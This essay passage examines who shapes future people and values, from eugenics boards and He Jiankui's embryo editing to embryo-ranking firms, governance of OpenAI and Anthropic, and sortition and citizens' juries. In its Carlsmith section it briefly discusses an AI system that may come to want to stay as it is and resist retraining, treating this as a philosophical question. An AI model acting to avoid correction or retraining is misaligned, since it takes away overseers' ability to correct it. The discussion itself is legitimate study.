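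Even honest donors would have produced few geniuses. Suppose that genes account for half the variation in IQ, that every donor has an IQ of 145 and that every mother is average. Half of the donor's 45-point advantage is then genetic on average, and a child inherits half of that, so the children's average IQ would be about 111. Only about 1% of them, or two out of 200, would reach 145.

Graham's views on the population were at least as ugly as Davenport's, and his science was not much better, but he did far less harm because women came to him by choice and could go elsewhere. Some of his legacy is even benign. Doctors used to choose sperm donors themselves, often medical students, and told patients little about them. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Plotz credits Graham with accidentally starting a revolution against these "dictatorial doctors" by letting customers choose.

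The children had no such choice. Doron Blake, the best known of them, told Plotz at 18 that he felt burdened by other people's expectations, and he called the idea of making geniuses "screwed-up".

### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third edited child was born later. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would be immune to the virus. Nobody has independently confirmed his work (Mother Jones, 2026).

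He Jiankui had money and laboratory skills, and he found couples who badly wanted children. This let him design people, though no official had given him that power. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the couples could not easily get what he offered elsewhere. The consent form described the project as developing an AIDS vaccine.

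The children did not need the edit, because clinics can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The changes He Jiankui reported also did not match the natural CCR5 mutation that protects some people from HIV, and one twin seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene. He therefore exposed the girls to unknown risks, which they could pass on to their own children, for a benefit that one of them probably would not get.

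Around the time He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, he and his colleagues published five ethical principles for this kind of work, including mercy towards families in need and opposition to editing for vanity. Anyone who screened scientists by their stated values would have approved him. But a Chinese court found that he had forged ethical review documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

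He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment involved deceit, poor science and a lack of supervision. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none raised the alarm publicly. China's rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China made implanting such embryos a specific crime in 2021.

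He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on embryo editing in a private laboratory with undisclosed funding, Mother Jones reports. He says he only wants to cure disease.

### Committees without power

Expert committees had discussed such experiments for years. In 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of America's National Academies dropped the requirement for broad agreement and said trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. He Jiankui claimed his project met those conditions.

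After his announcement, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including the gene-editing pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in the journal *Nature* for countries to ban such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission instead. In 2020 the commission said that nobody should try to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones. It recommended then limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them.

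Very few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, on average three-quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and implant an unaffected one. Editing is necessary only when nearly every embryo would be affected, as when both parents have cystic fibrosis. So although preventing disease is the best argument for editing embryos, in most cases it supports testing them instead.

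In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended an international registry of gene-editing research and a way for scientists to report rogue experiments. A third summit, in London in 2023, said that editing embryos for reproduction remained unacceptable. In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on the practice.

Most scientists seem to have complied, but it is hard to tell how much the committees influenced them. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos too, first against HIV and then against inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry said that this was premature, and he did not go ahead. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none explicitly allowed them. Scientists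 may therefore have been deterred by the risk of prison as well as the damage to their reputations from ignoring a committee.

Unlike North Carolina's board, these committees could not order anything done to anyone's body, though they could delay a treatment by being too cautious or encourage a reckless scientist by being too permissive. They also judged the safety of a technique, while the board judged the worth of people. But their members were experts appointed by other experts, and the public had no vote when one committee dropped the requirement for public agreement.

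### Investors and embryo companies

Private companies already sell a weaker form of selection that needs no gene editing. When a couple's fertility treatment produces several embryos, a company can read the embryos' DNA and rank them. According to Mother Jones, patients screen their embryos for extra chromosomes and easily detectable disorders in 44% of treatment cycles. Newer companies also calculate *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genes to predict traits such as height, heart disease or intelligence.

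By spring 2026 several of these companies had backers who were also heavily invested in artificial intelligence:

| Company | What it does | Backing or connection |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | Ranks embryos for hundreds of traits, including IQ | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund led an early $3.5 million round |
| Orchid | Screens embryos for disease, autism and intellectual disability | Its founder's career began with a Thiel fellowship |
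| Preventive | Researches embryo editing | $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| Manhattan Genomics | Researches embryo editing | Undisclosed investors; its founder also had a Thiel grant |

Companies that want to edit embryos for reproduction cannot yet do so in America. Preventive and Manhattan Genomics say they want to prevent disease, and Cathy Tie, the founder of Manhattan Genomics, says her company draws the line there. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, does not believe these assurances and says the "sole purpose" of embryo editors is improving babies. He supports editing in people who have already been born. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave KJ Muldoon, a baby with a deadly liver disorder, a gene-editing therapy made just for him. It changed cells in his liver, so his children should not inherit the change,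 whereas they could have inherited a change made when he was an embryo.

Defenders of embryo selection say it differs from eugenics because it is voluntary. The state forced people into the old programmes, while nobody has to buy a test from Nucleus. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, says that parents have no "universal ideal" of a child. He became interested in genetics after a 15-year-old cousin died, apparently from an undiagnosed inherited heart disorder. Israel pays for embryo testing, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children and is more common in Ashkenazi Jewish families. Few people would compare an Israeli couple who use it with North Carolina's eugenics board.

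The argument from consent is strong against coercion and explains why Graham did so little harm, but it is weaker as a defence of everything parents might choose. *From Public Eugenics to Private Eugenics* uses the term "private eugenics" for parents' selection of traits, because parents may believe they are improving their children. The children cannot consent to this, although nobody consents to ordinary conception either. Some defenders of such selection also care about more than individual choice. *Defending eugenics* (Anomaly, 2018) raises the concern that ambitious women who have pets instead of children may be harming the gene pool. Its author, Jonathan Anomaly, is now communications director of Herasight, another company that ranks embryos.

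The companies' knowledge is also limited. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that choosing among five embryos would raise a child's IQ by an average of only 2.5 points. The formula for selecting leaders also applies to embryos, and it shows why the gain is small. The highest-scoring of five embryos is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean score for its parents' embryos. If the score correlates 0.2 with IQ among siblings, and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 11 points around their family's average, the expected gain is 1.16 × 0.2 × 11 = 2.6 points. The chosen child would then have a higher IQ than one from a randomly picked embryo only about 57% of the time.

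Nucleus says the science has advanced significantly since then, and better scores would increase the gain. Anomaly himself calls looking at an embryo's predicted score in isolation "borderline nonsense", and thinks parents should consider serious disease first. Nucleus's simulations suggest screening can cut the risk of several common conditions by 27% to 67%. Such figures can mislead parents, because halving the risk of a disease that affects one person in a hundred would spare only one child in two hundred.

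Armstrong imagines clinics that turn skin cells into thousands of eggs, let parents choose among the resulting embryos, and then edit the chosen one. But with the same score as before, choosing among 1,000 embryos instead of five would raise the expected gain from 2.6 IQ points to only about 7. Limited knowledge will restrict how much investors can change human nature until the scores improve.

Elon Musk has at least 14 children, four of them with Shivon Zilis, who told his biographer that "he really wants smart people to have kids". The *Washington Post* reported that Musk had been a client of Orchid, though he has said that he stayed out of the genetic business because of "the Hitler problem". Rich people who got ahead by being clever may well overrate cleverness, as Muller's captains of industry would have overrated business sense. But many ordinary parents also want clever children, so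 a company could sell IQ predictions even if no investor imposed his ideals.

Parents can ignore the IQ score or refuse the test, so the investors have less power over any one family than a sterilisation board had, but more over what will be on sale. Congress bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, which leaves private investors to decide which traits scientists study first. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, expects much of their money to go towards work on intelligence, whatever the founders say now. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen campaigns for embryo editing in the hope that cleverer people could control artificial intelligence. When Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaires from taking over embryo editing, he said it was an interesting question that he hadn't thought about much.

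## The people who run AI companies

The makers of an AI system have far more control over it than embryo selection gives parents over a child. Embryo selection barely changes a child's expected IQ and leaves her values to chance and upbringing. AI developers can train a system, test how it behaves and retrain it until they are satisfied, and every copy will share the result. If such systems come to do much of the world's work and advise most people, whoever chooses the systems' values will influence what future generations care about.

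### Are we the Conditioners?

In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether people alive today might become Lewis's Conditioners, the few who decide the values of everyone after them. He found this worryingly plausible. AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the values their makers intend, treats values as natural things that engineers can shape, and many people who discuss it doubt that morality is objective. Powerful AI might also allow one generation to fix the values that guide the future. Even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be far fewer than the people who had to live with it.

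Carlsmith was partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects carelessly trained AI to kill everyone. If Yudkowsky is right, developers cannot avoid the problem by leaving an AI's values alone, because the values it picks up by default may be lethal.

Lewis thought it was tyranny to shape other people's values without an objective morality as a guide. Carlsmith replies that this would make ordinary parents tyrants too. A small child has no settled values to consult, so parents who teach her to share are partly deciding who she will be.

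He also distinguishes creating someone from changing someone. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and would be glad to exist. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. Foreseeing what Bob would choose doesn't make him a slave, because he can still think it over and act on his own reasons, just as he could if his character had come from blind causes.

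Lewis also denied that the Conditioners could consult their own sense of duty, but Carlsmith thinks they could. Someone who loves joy can refuse to make herself love cruelty because she can see what would happen to joy if she did.

These replies answer Lewis's claim that Conditioners could act only on whims, but they do less to address Russell's fear of rulers who breed docile subjects. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, and Carlsmith considers this tyranny even though the copies would be as glad to exist as Bob is. So people's gratitude for being created is poor evidence that their creator chose well.

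Carlsmith also concedes that training an AI today is often more like altering an existing person than creating a new one. Developers keep adjusting a system that already exists, and it may eventually want to stay as it is. If its interests matter morally, further training could resemble brainwashing. Carlsmith would accept this in self-defence. He would likewise accept shooting a Nazi with a dart that makes him kind if the Nazi were about to kill five children, but not doing the same to a law-abiding neighbour who likes stacking paperclips.

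He doesn't think leaving the future to nature is better in principle, since nature produced smallpox and dementia. But he wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice, and he wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. Companies racing one another are unlikely to provide such a process.

### How people come to run these companies

Many of the people who lead frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, began by warning about the technology. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI the same year. In an email to Elon Musk that May, made public in a later lawsuit, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.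 Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and set up a rival that they said would take safety more seriously. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

People who think AI is dangerous can campaign against it, study how to make it safer or stay away from it. To found an AI company, they must also believe that somebody will build it anyway and that they would do it better. They may be right about both, but this self-selection favours people who trust their own judgment. Suppose a hundred researchers are equally fit to run an AI company, and each misjudges their own fitness by a random amount. If only the most self-assured one founds a company, that founder will on average overrate themselves by 2.5 standard deviations of that error. The founder need not be worse than the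 other ninety-nine, but their confidence is almost no evidence that they are better.

A founder then needs enormous sums of money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. He notes that it would adopt most of the "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry did.

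Investors evidently don't mind a founder who talks about extinction. They might mind one who gave up a year's revenue because of that risk, and that founder would have trouble paying for the next model. Founders can therefore keep raising money more easily if their caution costs the company little.

None of this shows that the filters favour bad character, and personality tests could not easily show it either, because so few people run AI companies. If psychologists tested ten heads of AI companies and found no psychopaths, the rate among the kind of people who reach such posts could still be as high as one in four. Guessing at a leader's personality from interviews and gossip would be worse than useless. It is easier to examine what happens when somebody tries to remove one of these leaders. This matters a lot if, as Althaus and Baumann fear, a malevolent leader with advanced AI could become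 impossible to remove.

### Five days at OpenAI

In June 2023 an interviewer asked Altman why people should trust him. He said they shouldn't, because no one person should be trusted with this technology. He pointed out that he had no shares with extra votes and that OpenAI's board could fire him, which he thought was important.

The board fired Altman on 17 November. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design so that the market would not dictate how OpenAI built AI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). Four of the six directors turned against him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

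More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Their letter said the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft and the venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return, and he was chief executive again after five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

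In 2024, Toner said that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched its chatbot, ChatGPT. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the company's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that it did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Altman said he should have handled his disagreement with one director with more grace and care.

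Both accounts could be largely true, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without any particular danger in mind. Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence whether the board was right to fire Altman. Like Michels's Italian deputies, he proved too hard to replace. The board's legal power to dismiss him was not enough, because the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, who held valuable equity in the company, according to TIME.

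A crisis like this favors leaders whom employees and investors cannot do without. Those leaders may be indispensable because they are good at the job, as many of OpenAI's staff presumably thought. But people with a fortune at stake in a company are poor judges of whether it should slow down.

### Who has control on paper

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business, though it owned only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The two boards had nearly the same members, including Altman, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

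Anthropic has a more elaborate structure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out its five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
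| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |

The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, but their single Class F share outvotes all the other shareholders on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide. Lichtenberg explains that if they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the public's votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, so two people could control it when only three are left.

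Reuters contrasted this with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds the power. In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report, which The Straits Times carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That is a self-assessment, like the Danish candidates' ratings of their own honesty. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is better evidence, because keeping it would cost them a great deal. It suggests that they are not in it mainly for the money, but it is weak evidence of how much they want control, because the Class F share lets them give away the money and keep the votes.

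Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to represent the public. The company's paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that ordinary companies answer to their shareholders, while the public cannot charge them for the harm they do. Anthropic therefore gave five trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to choose directors. Its board picked the first five after a year-long search for people with good judgement and strong character. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The German socialist leaders similarly nominated one another, but a body that selects its own members can also keep up its standards if it starts with good people.

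The chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the only original trustee left. The original group also included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. In October 2026 the other trustees were the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and a national security expert, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

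Anthropic says that directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but can replace directors until a majority is willing to do so. But from the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can now overrule it. The employees' special votes expire along with the founders' share, so the Trust will be strongest after the founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for outsiders to take over.

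During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also cited OpenAI in warning that real power in an AI company may not match its formal structure.

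Hadfield's answer seems better. If the Trust's directors fired Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave just as OpenAI's did, and they would have as much money at stake. The main difference is that Anthropic's employees and founders would have a legal procedure for overruling the trustees, while OpenAI's employees had to revolt to overrule their board. The Trust could still do some good in situations that don't provoke a revolt, because directors it chose may ask questions that an investor's directors would not.

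### Who writes a model's values

A few employees write down the values a company wants its AI to have, so controlling the company is not quite the same as controlling those values. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the version published in January 2026, and Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic a few months earlier, helped write and revise it. He was helping to decide how an AI that millions of people use should think about right and wrong, two years after he had asked whether his generation might be the Conditioners.

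The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. That is more than Russell expected of officials, but the people the constitution restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic asked Claude models to comment on the text. It acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's approval is weak evidence in the document's favor, because training on the document produces that approval. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's loyal copies of the dictator.

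The public has had a small part in choosing the principles that AI companies set for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The result overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles, and the researchers trained an experimental model on it. Anthropic later added a principle about respect for disabled people to the constitution it was then using for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed some passages of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in response. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

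In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively, so the survey doesn't support simply handing responsibility for AI to officials. The question about responsible use concerned companies, and people may think better or worse of the individuals who run them.

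These people have repeatedly said that they should not be the ones to decide. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation gave the public no vote on its directors. When *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered "no one" and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. In an essay two months later, he listed AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to seize control.

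Plato would have approved of the reluctance, but it is easy to express, and so far these leaders have given up little power. Less than a year after Amodei's interview, Anthropic said in a filing that the votes of people who bought its shares would generally make no difference. The general public had no vote to lose, and stronger rights for shareholders would mostly have given power to investment funds. Leaders who wanted to share the decision more widely would have to give some of their control to people who have neither founded an AI company nor invested in one.

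## Lotteries, assemblies, markets and limits on power

A lottery gives power to people who have not founded a company, raised money or run a campaign, so it is the most direct answer to the complaint that the wrong people rise. Other proposals would give the decision to a group, let parents decide for their own children, or accept imperfect rulers and limit the damage they can do.

### Choosing leaders by lot

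Classical Athens chose its council of 500, its judges and most of its magistrates by lot (sortition), and inspected officials' accounts when they left office. It elected its generals, presumably because an incompetent one could lose a war. According to Xenophon, Socrates's accusers said he had mocked the system by saying that nobody would choose a ship's pilot by lot.

The Belgian historian David Van Reybrouck, quoted in Mehr Demokratie's *The price of the stage*, objects that elections "reward people who want to be elected". Lotteries don't entirely avoid this problem. Athenians volunteered for the draw, and people can refuse to join a modern citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group discusses a question of policy. Some groups accept invitations much more often than others, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), so organisers set quotas to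 restore the balance. Quotas can produce the right number of young people, but those who accept may still be unusually keen to take part in such discussions.

In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) gave small groups of students an imaginary survival task. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups led by whoever had scored highest on a leadership questionnaire. In a second experiment, groups with a random leader also did better than groups with no leader. The researchers suggest that leaders picked for their merits may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of unity.

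Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, repeated the test with 119 women at a college in Delhi. Groups ranked 15 objects by their usefulness after a plane crash in a desert, and the researchers measured how far each ranking differed from an expert's. The average difference was 82 with a random leader, 87 with a leader chosen by questionnaire and 86 with no leader.

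These results are much weaker than they look. Putting the 15 objects in a random order would give an average error of about 75, so the groups did worse than chance under every kind of leader. Each kind of leader had only seven groups, and the researchers counted each woman as a separate result although everyone in a group shared one score. With so few groups, a gap of five points could easily be luck. The questionnaire also asked the women to rate their own leadership skills, so the experiment compared choosing a leader by lottery with choosing the woman who rated herself highest.

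Elections are a stronger alternative to lotteries than questionnaires are. In Gaudeul and Keser's *The social preferences of democratically elected decision makers*, elected decision makers were generally more altruistic than those chosen at random or for their ability. In *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation*, people cooperated more when their group's leader had chosen a rule than when the same rule came from outside, but only if they had elected the leader. Corazzini, Kube and colleagues found that campaign promises, which leaders chosen by lot do not make, influenced how elected leaders later behaved, even when breaking the promises would not have damaged their reputations.

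### Drawing from a shortlist

A lottery among well-qualified candidates might keep some benefits of both methods. The University of Basel adopted one for professors in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted its appointments. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this lottery on 864 students in Zurich.

The students formed 144 groups of six and took a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups the highest scorer became leader, in another third the researchers drew the leader from the top three scorers, and in the rest they drew from all six. The leader then divided some money in a game like Bendahan's. The default gave the leader 220 points and the others 190 each. One selfish option gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, and the other gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each.

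Berger and colleagues expected that winning a competition would convince overconfident people that they deserved more than others. Their results for such people fit this. For leaders who greatly overestimated their own quiz scores, the estimated chance of a selfish choice was 42% after a competition, 32% after a lottery among all six and only 10% after a lottery among the top three. But leaders who underestimated their scores showed the opposite pattern, with figures of 15%, 27% and 55%. The numbers of leaders who chose selfishly were:

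| Method of choosing the leader | Leaders who overrated their score | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Overall, the three methods produced almost the same number of selfish leaders. Berger and colleagues set aside the leaders who weren't overconfident because they define hubris as requiring overconfidence. But followers lose just as much money when a modest leader takes it. Of the 48 leaders the shortlist produced, 25 still overrated themselves, compared with 28 after a competition.

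The lottery also produced less competent leaders. Leaders who won the competition had answered about 7 more questions correctly than their followers, while those drawn by lot from the top three had answered about 3.5 more. This difference would be smaller with more candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing from the top three of six candidates loses about 44% of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate, compared with about 12% for the top three of a hundred.

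A shortlist may still be worth using where bribery or family influence is the main danger, because neither can affect the final draw. However, somebody has to choose the people on the list. In 2021 about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a plan to draw federal judges by lot from a pool chosen by experts.

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Samuel Bagg argues that people chosen by lottery are better suited to overseeing officials than to making laws. Lawmaking is open-ended, and critics worry that powerful people would manipulate randomly chosen lawmakers. A panel that checks whether officials followed a rule has a narrower job. Such a panel could have reviewed the petitions that North Carolina's Eugenics Board approved, although its members would probably have shared many of the board's prejudices.

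### When a majority knows better

Committees and assemblies might make better decisions than their individual members. The best-known argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet stated in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same chance, *p*, of voting correctly, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If *p* is more than one half, a majority of three or more people is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is less than one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and its chance approaches zero as the group grows.

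The chance that exactly *k* members are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Take eleven members who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22%. Adding the chances for seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven gives about 75%, so the majority is right three times in four. With 101 members it would be right about 98% of the time. But if each of the eleven were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 25% of the time.

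By this reasoning, a small assembly wastes information. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes this point about sortition, which leaves out the knowledge of people who aren't chosen. But members of a small assembly have time to learn. If a few days of study raised each of the eleven members' chance of being right from 60% to 70%, their majority would be right about 92% of the time. Without that study, an assembly would need about 49 members to do as well.

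The independence assumption often fails, because people who read the same books make the same mistakes. Suppose half the questions before an eleven-member committee are straightforward, and each member gets 90% of them right. On the other half, each member gets only 30% right, because they all learned the same false idea as students. Each member is right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is right on almost all of the straightforward questions and only 8% of the others, which makes 54% overall. The committee does worse than any of its members alone, and adding more members of the same kind would bring its accuracy down toward 50%.

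Committees on heredity have had this problem. Adding more doctors who trusted IQ scores to a sterilisation board would only have made its errors more consistent. A member who had reached his views differently, as Muller had by comparing foster children with twins, would have helped more than several more followers of Davenport.

The theorem also applies only when a question has a correct answer. A committee's question about whether an edit damages other genes has one. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to whether parents should be free to edit a child to prevent deafness, since some deaf people regard deafness as a way of life and not a defect. If 60% of an assembly vote to allow such editing, that shows what most members want, which matters in a democracy, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are right. Anyone who believes that moral questions have correct answers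 still has to explain why most people would find them, given that majorities have approved of slavery and of sterilising the poor.

### Two juries on embryo editing

Britain and Australia have each held a citizens' jury on editing human genes. A citizens' jury is a small assembly that hears from experts before it makes recommendations. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes four days of discussion near Cambridge in September 2022. The jurors discussed whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions.

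All 21 jurors had a genetic condition or a close relative with one. The organisers advertised through patient groups and chose 24 of the 95 eligible applicants at random, within quotas that favoured women, people of reproductive age, ethnic minorities and people who had considered testing their embryos. Three fell ill and could not attend. All three were Black British people with sickle cell disease or a related blood disorder, so the jury lost some of the people the quotas were meant to include.

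The jurors voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law. They wanted editing to be available through publicly funded health services, only when no alternative existed, and never for enhancement. They also wanted the law to protect people from discrimination based on whether they had been edited. The minority could not support editing at present because they were so worried about how society already treats disabled people.

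This vote is weaker evidence than it seems on whether editing should go ahead, because the words "any circumstances" and "consider" set a low bar. The organisers also told jurors to assume that editing would one day be perfectly accurate, which let them concentrate on ethics but removed one of the best reasons to say no. The organiser belongs to the same company as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics research centre, but jurors heard from speakers on both sides, including a bioethicist who argued that society should accommodate disability instead of trying to remove it.

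The Australian jury met in Canberra in June 2021. Nicol and colleagues, in *Genome editing: formulating an Australian community response*, describe how they first mapped the main public views on gene editing, then chose 23 people who reflected both those views and the population's demographics. Most jurors wanted to restrict human gene editing to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing deaths in childhood. They thought edits that children could inherit should wait for more safety research and public discussion.

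The Australian jury was more cautious, but the two results are hard to compare because the people who design a jury have a good deal of power over its answer. The British organisers recruited people affected by genetic disease and told them to take accuracy for granted, whereas the Australian organisers recruited for a range of opinions and asked a broader question.

Small juries are also imprecise. If 55% of a country supported a proposal, a perfectly random jury of 21 would have a majority against it about a third of the time. Nicol and colleagues warn against treating such outcomes as "decisive".

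Neither jury had any power to change the law. The British organisers said in *Citizens jury votes for government to begin serious discussion* that they would share the report with policymakers. A student essay, *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), expresses doubt that the report had much effect on them. Two Australian jurors presented their findings to officials who make medical research policy, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*. One of the jurors, Stephen Merrett, called it "enormously encouraging" that the officials had listened.

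Assemblies can have real influence when a government commits to responding. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) notes that Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion led to a referendum and then to legalisation. Parliament had set up the assembly, and the whole electorate made the final decision in 2018.

### Leaving the choice to parents

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, doubted that any group should decide what people will be like. He noticed that scientists who wrote about genetic improvement gave great prominence to intelligence, and he asked whether they would give enough weight to other good qualities. He did not think that doctors, politicians, civil servants or a committee of "businessmen, trade unionists, academics, lawyers and a clergyman" would be much better. Inheritance by chance produces an enormous variety of people, and Glover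 feared that any group in control would restrict that variety to what its own limited outlook allowed.

This argument is stronger than Russell's in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the custodians are average, selfish or cruel. Even an admirable committee could fail to value a quality that none of its members had.

The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested a way to do without a custodian. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a "genetic supermarket" where prospective parents would order the characteristics they wanted for their children, "within certain moral limits". He thought its great virtue was that nobody would make a central decision about future human types.

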